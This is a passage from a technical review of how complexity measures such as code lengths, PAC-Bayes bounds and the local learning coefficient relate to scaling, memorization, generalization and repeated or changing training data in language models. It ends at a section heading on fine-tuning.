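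To make this precise, they use an artificial source of sentences. A fixed set of parameters governs the syntax. The facts come from a random process in which each sentence either repeats an earlier fact, usually a common one, or introduces a new one. For a Bayesian learner with n sentences, they prove that the excess code length per sentence is at most about

$$\frac{C_{\text{knw}}}{n^{1-\alpha}} + \frac{C_{\text{syn}}}{n}$$

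apart from logarithmic factors, where α is a constant of the fact process between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α of the scaling law). Multiplying by n gives the total. The syntax part grows no faster than a logarithmic factor allows, while the part for facts can grow as n^α. One corpus can therefore follow two growth laws at once, and the faster one dominates in the end. An α of about 0.63 would match Besiroglu and colleagues' fit.

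This result shows that a plausible source could produce the observed scaling, but not that facts cause it. Longer arguments or subtler grammar could also supply structure at many scales. The proof gives only an upper limit on the excess.

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the size of the smallest "teacher" network that comes within a given distance of the best possible performance. A data source is simple if a small teacher gets very close, and complex if each improvement requires a much larger one. They show that if the required size grows polynomially as the permitted distance shrinks, the risk falls as a power law in the number of training examples.

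Dziugaite and Roy also use their bounds to infer how complex real data are. The bounds guarantee fast learning on simple data, so if real networks learn slowly, the data are probably not simple. They compare their predicted scaling with published measurements and find evidence for lower limits on the complexity of standard benchmarks. The bounds apply to networks drawn at random from those that fit or nearly fit the data, not to networks found by gradient descent, so the inference depends on how well the theory describes ordinary training.

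### When the model stays the same size

A fixed model has a finite number of parameters, each with finite precision, so the information it holds must eventually stop growing, whatever the data source. Before then, that information can grow as a power law for a long time. Bialek and colleagues note that a patch of visual cortex that helps recognize objects has about 5 billion synapses, while a person sees at most about a billion examples in ten years. They conclude that with so few examples per synapse, the logarithmic growth expected for a fixed number of parameters is irrelevant in practice, and the learner behaves as if it had no fixed number of parameters.

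For the 7-billion-parameter model, the area estimate reaches 25 billion bits after about 200 billion tokens, or 28 tokens per parameter. This estimate is too high, so the model probably reaches its ceiling later. Developers who train small models on trillions of tokens may well reach it.

If the model grows with the data, its storage capacity grows too. At 20 tokens per parameter, the estimated information per parameter falls from 3.3 bits at 10¹¹ tokens to 0.61 bits at 10¹³. Storage therefore becomes less of a constraint as scale increases, even though the total information keeps rising.

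Pan and colleagues tested how a model's capacity affects its learning of facts that appear with very different frequencies. Each model failed to learn facts below a threshold frequency, even after sufficient training, and larger models had lower thresholds. For a model of fixed size, additional text would therefore mostly repeat facts that the model already knows or can't retain.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* found that quantization, which rounds a model's parameters to lower precision, did more damage to Pythia checkpoints from later in training. This suggests that a fixed model needs more precise parameter values when it is trained for longer. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision*, more pretraining can eventually make the rounded model worse.

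The required precision rises slowly, however. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, one more bit per parameter halves the rounding errors and cuts the damage to a quarter. If damage grows as D^0.53, about 0.27 extra bits per parameter offset a doubling of the data. The required precision then grows logarithmically with data, at roughly half the rate that the theory of regular models predicts. For 7 billion parameters, ten times more data would add about 6 billion bits, while the area estimate rises by 234 billion bits between one and ten trillion tokens.

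Even the smaller figure may be too high, because *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* attributes the growing damage largely to learning rates, not to the additional tokens. A model that needs more precision also hasn't necessarily learned more, since training can make the same predictions more sensitive to rounding. Although the damage grows during training, Finzi and colleagues found that larger Pythia models lost less from 4-bit rounding when tokens per parameter stayed the same.

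### Measurements that would decide

The most direct test would be to train one model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and record its requential code length each time. With a β of 0.37, power-law growth would multiply the length by 4.3 at each step. Logarithmic growth would add the same amount at each step, and bounded growth would add less and less.

If the length levels off, repeating the experiment with larger models helps show why. A plateau that rises in proportion to the number of parameters reflects the model's capacity. If the plateau stays the same, the source has probably run out of structure that this kind of model can learn. Because models can forget what they learned earlier, finding the limit on storage would also require a separate test of what the model can still predict.

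Loss curves are weaker evidence because estimating β requires estimating the irreducible loss E, which nobody can observe. The original Chinchilla fit had a β of about 0.28, and Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.37 from the same experiments. With the original constants, the formula gives about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens instead of 71 billion, and using ten times as much data multiplies the total by about 5.2 instead of 4.3.

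Artificial sources with known answers would help calibrate the code. The code's length should level off on the eight-symbol sequences and grow roughly as n^α on the sentences of Pan and colleagues, as long as the model has enough capacity to store the facts. A code that passed both tests would be more credible on web text.

A rising code length could not prove that the structure in text is unbounded. Every code length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so a plateau would show that a short description exists, but continued growth might only mean that this kind of learner can't find one. For example, the ordinary transformer's description of rule 54 kept getting longer as compute increased, but the looped model found a much shorter one.

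## Whether a complexity measure shows what a model has learned

Even an exact count of the bits a model has taken from its data might add nothing to what we can learn about the model from its loss. Urdshals and colleagues hope for more because a network can reach a given loss either by memorizing its training data, which takes up a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which takes up a small share. A measure that distinguished the two could help predict how the network behaves on unfamiliar data. In one-pass training, the loss already helps distinguish them, because memorized text doesn't help a model predict new text. It is harder to distinguish models that predict new text equally well by different means, such as one that relies on surface patterns and one that has learned a rule.

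### Memorized detail and reusable structure

A language model may give the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ because the question was in its training data or because it can multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore don't treat a model's ability to produce a text as proof of memorization. They divide the information a model has about a training passage into generalization, which reflects the source of the text, and unintended memorization, which is specific to the passage. They separate the two with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. Unintended memorization is the number of bits needed to encode the passage with the reference model, minus the number needed with whichever of the two models predicts it better.

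Suppose a passage takes 700 bits to encode without any model, 200 with the reference model and 150 with the trained model. The trained model saves 550 bits. The reference model also saves 500 of these, so they count as generalization, and the other 50 count as unintended memorization. If the passage took 220 bits with the trained model, unintended memorization would be zero.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training it on data that allow no generalization. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. As the number of strings grew, the number of bits a model stored rose to a ceiling roughly proportional to its number of parameters. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit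 numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9 percent.

These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to pack the strings. They also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the experiment with random labels and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 5.5 billion bits instead of 25 billion.

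Morris and colleagues then trained models on short passages of web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorized small datasets. Just before the information in a dataset exceeded what the model could store, adding data made the loss on new text worse. Beyond that point, the loss on new text began to improve and unintended memorization fell. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, and that this makes it generalize. With the largest datasets, the models could complete training passages only about as often as passages they had never seen.

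Large language models are well past this point. At 20 tokens per parameter and a loss of 2 nats per token, the training text contains about 58 bits per parameter, or 16 times the measured capacity. Morris and colleagues predict that with 100 or more tokens per parameter, nobody could tell from the loss on an average passage whether the model had trained on it. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes data without duplicates. A model may still memorize a passage that is unusual or that appears many times. The experiments were also far from one-pass training. Each model trained on random strings processed about 2 billion of them, so it saw a dataset of 100,000 strings about 20,000 times.

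The capacity figure alone doesn't show how a model has used its capacity. A transformer trained on random strings and the same transformer trained on web text might hold similar numbers of bits. Comparison with a reference model shows the difference, but it doesn't fully separate memorization from generalization. The reference model's training data included the smaller model's, so a passage that both models memorized would count as generalization.

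### Chess notation and data selection

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity paper reports an experiment in which complexity was a better guide than loss to what a model had learned. They trained transformers on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. A model given the moves first can follow them to work out the position, while one given the position first has the harder task of predicting moves that lead to it. The position-first order had higher epiplexity and higher loss.

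Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on two new tasks. Both did equally well on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move. The models trained on the position-first order were significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one player is in a given position. These models had the higher pretraining loss, so anyone choosing by loss would have picked the worse model for this task.

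Finzi and colleagues think that predicting moves from a final position forces a model to develop a richer representation of the board. A simpler possible explanation is that the advantage comes partly from familiarity with the format. The evaluation task presents positions in the same notation as the pretraining data. A model trained on the position-first order has practiced using that notation to predict what follows, whereas a model trained on the other order only had to write it at the end of a game. Comparing more orders, including some with high epiplexity and an unhelpful format, would help separate the two explanations.

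Their other example is Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which two of them published with other researchers in 2025. ADO adjusts the mixture of training data during a run, favoring the sources on which the loss is falling fastest. The ADO team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. ADO gave better average results on seven tasks than sampling in the Pile's natural proportions, and a lower loss on two other collections of web text. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from the loss curves of both runs, and the estimate was higher with ADO.

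This supports the idea that text with more learnable structure is more useful, but it compares only two ways of choosing data. The higher estimate is also unsurprising, because ADO selects text on which the loss is falling quickly, and the estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final value. ADO therefore comes close to maximizing the estimate directly. The better results on other tasks are more informative, since ADO didn't optimize for them.

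Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". They don't present it as a guarantee of transfer, because a model may learn a lot from a dataset that is unrelated to its intended task. On the chess puzzles, for example, the extra structure didn't help.

### Learning coefficients and stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes in the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) coincide with changes in what a model does. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. Wherever the estimate briefly leveled off, they marked a boundary between stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and internal structure during each stage.

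| Training steps | Change found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
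| After 17,000 | None |

When the first half of a name reappears in a text, the heads in the fourth row use information from those in the third to predict that the second half will follow again. Researchers had already identified this mechanism, called an induction circuit, as a source of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of a text to better predict later ones.

The LLC estimate sometimes fell as the model improved, including between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the circuit was forming. It also fell in a second model, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. During that fall, the second model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a change that wasn't visible in the loss on ordinary data. Many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero at the same time,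 which Hoogland and colleagues think accounts for part of the fall. Several standard measures of curvature didn't show the same stages.

The method works without anyone knowing in advance what to look for, but it can't identify what changed. Hoogland and colleagues used separate tests, such as measuring where each attention head attends, to find out what changed in each stage. They looked for changes after they knew where the stages began and ended, and a training run contains so many changes that almost any interval would probably include some. They got similar stages with other random starting points, but they describe their two models as case studies and don't claim that a change in the LLC causes a change in behavior.

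A stronger test would be to predict a change before it happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that nobody has yet done this with the LLC. Researchers have since applied the LLC and related methods to much larger models. According to Ji and colleagues, the largest are the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. Neither study repeats the original test at scale, because no one had independently worked out which mechanisms those models use.

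### Checkpoints that look the same and behave differently

The strongest evidence against relying on existing complexity measures comes from OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave these checkpoints simple tests in which a superficial pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved problem whose answer breaks the sequence. If the unsolved problem after three solved ones is 68 − 60, a model that follows the pattern answers 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8.

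OLMo3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 81 percent on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. The fall and recovery happened within about 40 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the training so far. Pretraining loss and accuracy on ten common datasets looked stable over the same period. Similar swings occurred on other tests and in the Apertus models.

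Wen and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to the right answers, so they don't come from small changes that flip the top answer. One more training step made almost no difference, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits for general solutions compete with circuits for shallow patterns, and that the most recent training data determine which kind dominates.

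The differences also lasted through later training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to choose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that generalized well and one at 4.9 trillion that generalized badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 percent. After general training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust (53 percent versus 21 percent) to attacks in which someone writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Models with equal loss may therefore score equally on familiar benchmarks, as other work from 2025 found, and still differ greatly elsewhere.

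Wen and colleagues then tested whether complexity could identify the checkpoints that generalize well. They applied five formulas in seven ways to the models' activations (the numbers passed between layers) or to the gradients of individual examples. Some formulas count how many independent directions the activations or gradients spread over. Others measure the total size of the gradients, how much of it lies in one direction, and how similar the gradients of different examples are. For each layer, they calculated how each measure correlated with the probability of correct answers across checkpoints, and they reported the result for the best layer.

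The average best-layer correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but even a random measure reached 0.4 because, with many layers to choose from, one of them will correlate with almost anything by chance. A measure could reach 0.7 to 0.9 on some datasets and have little relation to accuracy on others. The same measure could also have a strong positive correlation in one layer and a strong negative one in another. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalized well could have either high or low complexity.

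Wen and colleagues conclude that a good solution can be simple or complex and that no single measure of complexity captures generalization. Their experiment supports this only for the measures they tried, which didn't include code lengths, PAC-Bayes bounds or the LLC.

Two of the missing measures would probably have done badly, though. A requential code length can't fall during training, so it couldn't have tracked the drop in accuracy. If it grows with data at the rate that scaling laws suggest, it would have risen by only about 1 percent over those 40 billion tokens. The loss was stable and the number of parameters didn't change, so a PAC-Bayes bound based on a quantized file would hardly have changed either, unless the damage from quantization did. The LLC can rise or fall, and it's not obvious which it would have done.

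### Equal code lengths with different contents

Suppose a program invents a country with 1,000 towns and puts each town on one of 1,024 rivers, chosen at random. Each town's river takes 10 bits to specify, so learning all of them takes 10,000 bits. The program runs twice and produces two different countries. Someone trains two identical networks, one on descriptions of each country, until each network gives the correct river for every town in its country.

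The two datasets differ only in which names go together, so the two networks have the same loss, code length, PAC-Bayes bound and LLC, apart from chance differences in training. Yet each network can only guess when asked about the other country. A third network that used its 10,000 bits for grammar would have the same code length, but its knowledge would apply to sentences nobody has written yet.

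Counting shows that the problem isn't specific to any one measure. A whole number up to ten billion takes at most 34 bits to write down. If a model contains ten billion bits of information, even an exact measurement of its code length can't identify what those bits are, because many different models must have the same code length.

A developer may only want to know whether a model solves a problem by a general rule or from memory. A single measure of complexity can distinguish the two if other information has already ruled out other possibilities and the two differ in complexity. The chess comparison nearly met these conditions, since the games were the same and only their order differed. But web text allows a vast number of possible solutions, and some general ones will be more complex than some shallow ones. The total complexity also combines the bits for one skill with the bits for everything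 else.

Total complexity may also change very little when a model's behavior changes in an important way. A model can contain one circuit for copying a pattern and another for doing sums, and a small adjustment to their relative strength might be enough to switch which one controls the answer. If such adjustments caused OLMo3-32B's swings, as the hypothesis about competing circuits suggests, its total complexity could have stayed almost constant throughout.

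### Measuring one subset of the data or one part of the model

One response is to measure complexity separately for different kinds of data. In the example with two countries, the number of bits a network has learned about each country shows which one it trained on, but so does the network's loss on questions about each country. Measuring complexity for one kind of data is therefore useful only if it shows something that the loss on that data doesn't.

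A complexity measure could show whether a model has learned a table or a rule. Suppose two models correctly multiply every pair of numbers below 100, one from a stored table and the other with a general method. Their losses on those problems are equal, but the method may have a much shorter description than the table. A developer could also tell the models apart by asking them to multiply larger numbers. The measure would be most useful when no such test is available, perhaps because nobody knows which unfamiliar situations to try.

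*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the LLC in this way. It measures the complexity of one component of a model on any chosen kind of data, by varying only that component's parameters and calculating the loss only on that data. It applies the method to small language models like the one Hoogland and colleagues studied. The curves for different attention heads are similar at first, then diverge into patterns distinctive to each type of head. Changing the data shows which kinds of text each head specializes in. These measurements are more informative than a single total, but interpreting them still requires knowing what the heads do and what the chosen data contain.

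Ji and colleagues tested the idea in a larger model, Pythia-1B, using their bracket-closing task. They first used interventions, without any geometry, to identify the 26 of 144 components that perform the task. In one of these components, they removed the part of the model's internal signals that records which brackets are open. Accuracy dropped from 61 to 15 percent, whereas removing random parts of the same size left it between 58 and 63 percent. They then estimated the LLC of every component and compared it with the effect of switching that component off. In the fully trained model, the rank correlation was 0.64. It was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, though they hadn't identified which components handle brackets there.

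The results over the course of training were less encouraging. One version of the LLC estimate counts the directions in which a component can't move freely. It tracked changes in importance fairly well for components outside the circuit (median correlation 0.47) but poorly for the components that do the task (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that the latter become more important by producing stronger outputs in directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't change the count.

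They give a one-parameter example. A model predicts a normally distributed quantity with variance 1 and mean sθ, where the correct value of θ is 1 and s is a fixed positive number. The loss caused by an error in θ is ½s²(θ − 1)², so the LLC is ½ for every s. Setting θ to zero causes a loss of ½s², which can be very small or very large depending on s. The LLC therefore shows that θ affects the loss, but not by how much.

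Measuring components one at a time can also mislead when several do the same job. Take a network whose output is a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Changing either number alone leaves the output at 1, so both appear useless when measured separately, but setting both to 0 drops the output to 0. Pythia-1B's first layer has a milder form of this redundancy. Switching off all eight of its attention heads together did far more damage than the total from switching them off one at a time. Over the course of training, the sum of curvatures measured head by head correlated with the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03).

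### An experiment that would settle it

Wen and colleagues have already produced suitable models. They continued pretraining from one OLMo3-32B checkpoint separately on three selections of the original data: random text, text that had encouraged pattern-following on the arithmetic test during the original run, and text that had encouraged doing the sums. The model trained on random text kept swinging between the two behaviors, while the other two each settled on the behavior their text had encouraged.

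A useful complexity measure should distinguish these runs. Researchers could take checkpoints from all three, and the original checkpoints around 2.19 trillion tokens, and measure the LLC, the compressed size at a fixed loss tolerance and the requential code length. To make the requential code practical to compute, they could treat the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens as already known and encode only what the model learns over the next 20 billion tokens. They would have to check that the student model, which the requential code describes, shows the same swing as the original, because otherwise its code length would not be evidence about the original.

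The restricted versions of each measure should use ordinary arithmetic problems, with no misleading sequence in the answers. The test is whether complexity on these problems predicts what a model will do when the pattern and the sum disagree. The natural baseline is the loss on the same problems. A second baseline should be a random measure with layers and settings chosen just as freely, since that freedom alone produced a correlation of 0.4 in the original study.

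The researchers should choose every setting on half of the tests, then predict the results of the other half before running it. They could also predict which checkpoints will do best after further training on mathematics. If a restricted measure beats both competitors, it contains information that the loss lacks about what the model has learned. If only the whole-model measures fail, it is probably because they add up too many unrelated things. If the restricted measures fail too, developers would do better to write more tests like those of Wen and colleagues, which require only short prompts and already identify the better checkpoints.

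## Repeated data, continual training and changing sources

Most of the arguments so far assume that fresh text keeps arriving from one source. In practice, developers reuse their best text, add text written by other models, and change the mixture while a model trains. Reusing text brings back the fixed dataset that complexity measures were designed for, and changing the source can make it unclear what a measure refers to.

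### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites those dates. According to Kim and colleagues, web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

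*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports what is probably the largest corpus among recent open models, with more than 32 trillion tokens, or about a tenth of the estimated stock. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion tokens, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a target of about 20 trillion for the first of two phases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their datasets.

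Developers repeat text well before they run out of it, because they would rather reuse good text than add mediocre text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training data drawn from web collections that others had already sorted by quality. The developers made several passes over the best and the synthetic tiers and left out the large medium-quality tier. Their count of about 23 trillion tokens for the first phase includes these repeats.

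Synthetic text is the other way to extend a limited supply of training data. *It's All Training* (2026) compares a 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text with two identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions, even after the other two had received extra training in the answer format. But Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining, and notes that purely synthetic training has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks.

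### What a repeated token is worth

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. Suppose a model makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and ends with the loss it would have had after 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The three extra passes covered 3 billion tokens and lowered the loss as much as another 2.4 billion fresh tokens would have, so a repeated token was worth 0.8 of a fresh one.

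In the main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value fell with every further pass. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

They also measured how much higher the loss was than after the same amount of training on fresh text. For N parameters, U distinct tokens and R passes, they fitted

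$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

For a model with 300 million parameters, training for four passes over 6 billion tokens gives a loss about 0.003 bits per byte higher than training on the same amount of fresh data. With four passes over 600 million tokens, the difference is about 0.03 bits per byte, or roughly 0.1 nats per token.

The ratio N/U is the number of parameters per distinct token, so parameter count matters again once data repeat. On a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the distinct data grew in proportion to the model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repeats for mathematical text even rises with model size when larger models get proportionally more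 tokens. It also finds that the kind of text matters more than model size.

But the three numbers N, U and R don't determine the loss. Chai and Xiong raised it by up to 0.46 bits per byte by repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fixes the share of training tokens that come from a repeated pool and varies the size of the pool, and therefore the number of repeats. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. A plausible reason is that a large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as fresh text, while a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity. A complexity measure based only on counts would miss both effects, but a code length computed from the training run might reflect them.

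### Code lengths over several passes

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their requential code could predict overfitting. They trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens and used the code length to compute the PAC-Bayes bound during training. The bound was lowest after about one pass. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the complexity penalty rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound gradually got worse.

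The penalty rises because the code gets longer with every step, while the number of distinct tokens it is divided by stays at 100 million. A quantized file would not show this increase, since it has the same length after one pass as after fifty.

The bound correctly predicts that the gap between training and test loss grows, but it is a poor guide to when to stop. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a second pass was nearly as useful as fresh text, and the best models of Kim and colleagues made 8 or 16 passes over 200 million tokens. The bound only limits how high the loss can be, so it can rise while the loss is still falling. Qiu and colleagues also don't report the model's size in this experiment, which makes it hard to compare with the scaling laws.

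The shortest description of the model can't keep growing with the number of passes. Anyone who has the text, the training program and the random seed can rebuild the model after any number of passes, and stating that number takes only a few bits. In the prequential code, Alice therefore sends each batch only once, and Bob can make further passes on his own. If the text takes an average of 4 nats per token to encode on arrival, 100 million tokens take about 580 million bits, and the model's description never needs to be longer than that plus the program. The requential code has no such limit and keeps getting longer for as long as the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

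With repeated passes, the estimate of the model's share of the prequential message also depends on which final loss one subtracts. In the earlier example with five batches of 1,000 tokens, the message took 29,700 nats and the estimate was 9,700. Suppose further passes lower the training loss to 1.0 nats per token and raise the loss on new text to 5.0. Subtracting the training loss gives 24,700 nats, which includes what the model has memorized, and subtracting the loss on new text gives 4,700.

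### Limited text and ample compute

Developers who have more compute than text can use the extra compute for larger models, more passes over the text or ensembles. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of text and extrapolated the results of each option to unlimited compute. The loss of a single, well-regularized model approached 3.43 nats per token as its size increased. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approached 3.34 as the number of members increased, or 3.27 after tuning. Three members were enough to beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

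In the tuned ensemble, each member made more passes over the data with less weight decay than the best single model, so each overfitted more. Averaging their outputs evidently canceled much of the harm. Kim and colleagues estimate that a developer who increased both the size and the number of members could match the loss the standard recipe would reach with 5.17 times as much text.

Baron and colleagues also included ensembles in their recipe for allocating compute. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe that kept weight decay fixed reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and more compute raised the loss. With adjusted weight decay and ensembles, the loss fell below 3.20 nats at 10²⁰ operations and kept falling as compute increased.

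These results are evidence against using parameter count to measure complexity, even when data repeat. Baron and colleagues point out that adding parameters to one model speeds up overfitting, whereas adding members to an ensemble usually reduces it, although both increase the total number of parameters. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the extra parameters being in the finished model.

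A requential code ranks ensembles more sensibly, since a larger ensemble needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. But Qiu and colleagues measured this only in one-pass training. Repeating the measurement on Kim and colleagues' ensembles would show whether the code also explains why ensembles overfit less.

### Guarantees when the source changes

Developers often change the source during pretraining. The LLM-jp-4 team improved its corpus while the model was training and switched to the new version partway through. The Motif 3 team adjusted the data mixture at every step, and the A.X K2 team added text in the style of instructions and answers in the later stages.

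The token-level PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid when the data source changes, because they compare each token with a fresh draw, after the same context, from the source in use at that moment. But they cover an average over the whole training history. If a model trains on 9 trillion tokens of web text and then 1 trillion tokens of code, nine tenths of the tokens in that average are web text.

Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, also allow the model to change over time. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove guarantees that hold at every sample size at once, so a developer can check the bound after each batch and stop whenever the result looks good. The two ideas can be combined. Let Pᵢ be a distribution over models that the developer fixes before batch i arrives, and Qᵢ one chosen afterwards. Let ℓᵢ be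 a model's loss on the batch and eᵢ its expected loss on that batch, given everything that came before. If losses lie in an interval of width Δ, then for any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all n at once,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{Q_i}[e_i] \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{Q_i}[\ell_i] \;+\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P_i)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} \;+\; \frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{8}$$

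The proof resembles the one for tokens. Averaging exp(λ(eᵢ − ℓᵢ) − λ²Δ²/8) over Pᵢ gives a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the product of these factors stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Moving from Pᵢ to Qᵢ then adds the KL divergence between them to the bound.

In this bound, complexity is the total distance the models move as the data arrive. If the developer evaluates the model that existed before each batch, Qᵢ equals Pᵢ, the distance is zero, and the bound reduces to the guarantee that one-pass training provides through its loss curve. If the source keeps changing and each batch requires a move of κ nats, the penalty stays at about Δ√(κ/2) as n grows, even with the best λ.

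The bound also doesn't limit the loss on the next batch. Suppose the average loss over 1,000 batches is 3.0 nats per token, and batch 1,001 comes from a new programming language and has a loss of 9. The average rises only to 3.006, so a guarantee about the average can remain true even though the model has failed on the new source. A guarantee about future batches requires an assumption about how the source may change. For instance, if the total variation distance between the new source and the old one is at most 0.1, a fixed model's expected loss can rise by at most 0.1Δ, which is still 1.5 nats per token when the loss range Δ is 15 nats.

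### Code lengths when the model forgets

A prequential code can transmit any sequence of data, even if the source changes. After a change, the new text takes more bits to encode at first, because the model predicts it badly.

However, the estimate of how much information the finished model holds can be wrong. Suppose a model trains on a million tokens from source A and then a million from source B.

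| Source | Loss on arrival (nats per token) | Loss at the end of that source | Loss under the final model | Arrival minus final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | +0.8 |

While learning B, the model has forgotten much of A. The estimate for A is therefore minus 500,000 nats, but a description length can't be negative. The total for both sources, 300,000 nats, looks reasonable but includes this meaningless estimate.

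The estimate is wrong because it relies on the final model being a good way to encode the old data. Alice can do better by ignoring that model and encoding source A as she did originally, at 3.0 nats per token. Using the shorter encoding for each source gives zero for A and 800,000 nats for B. Yang and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply here, because it requires the final model to predict the training data at least as well as an ideal observer who knows the training procedure. On average, such an observer would do no worse than 3.0 nats per token on source A.

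Using the model from the end of each stage gives 300,000 nats for A and 800,000 for B, or 1.1 million in total. This is an estimate of everything the model learned, including what it later forgot. Requential codes also include forgotten information, and Qiu and colleagues consider it an open question whether one could remove it. A developer who wants to know how much a model has retained therefore needs a different number.

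Epiplexity avoids part of this problem because it describes the whole dataset, including any change of source, rather than a particular model. Its value would depend on the order of the sources and where the change occurs.

### The LLC when the loss or the parameters move

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the region around a solution where the loss stays low, so its value depends on the choice of loss. In a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both at zero, suppose the excess loss is w₁² on source A and w₁² + w₂² on source B. The LLC is then ½ on A and 1 on B, so switching sources doubles it even though the model hasn't changed.

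The model may also not be at a minimum of the new loss. Suppose the loss on the new source is (w − 1)² and the trained parameter is still at w = 0. Unless the sampler is constrained, it moves towards w = 1, where the loss is lower. With nβ at 30, the estimate is about −29.5, while the coefficient at the true minimum is ½. Ji and colleagues got negative values for a similar reason when their sampler improved Pythia-1B on brackets.

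With continual training, the parameters may never settle near a minimum of any fixed loss. One can still compare checkpoints on a fixed set of held-out text by replacing the loss with the divergence from each checkpoint's own predictions. The result would describe how precisely the parameters determine the model's current behavior on that text, but not whether that behavior is good.

### Fine-tuning, prompts and reinforcement learning

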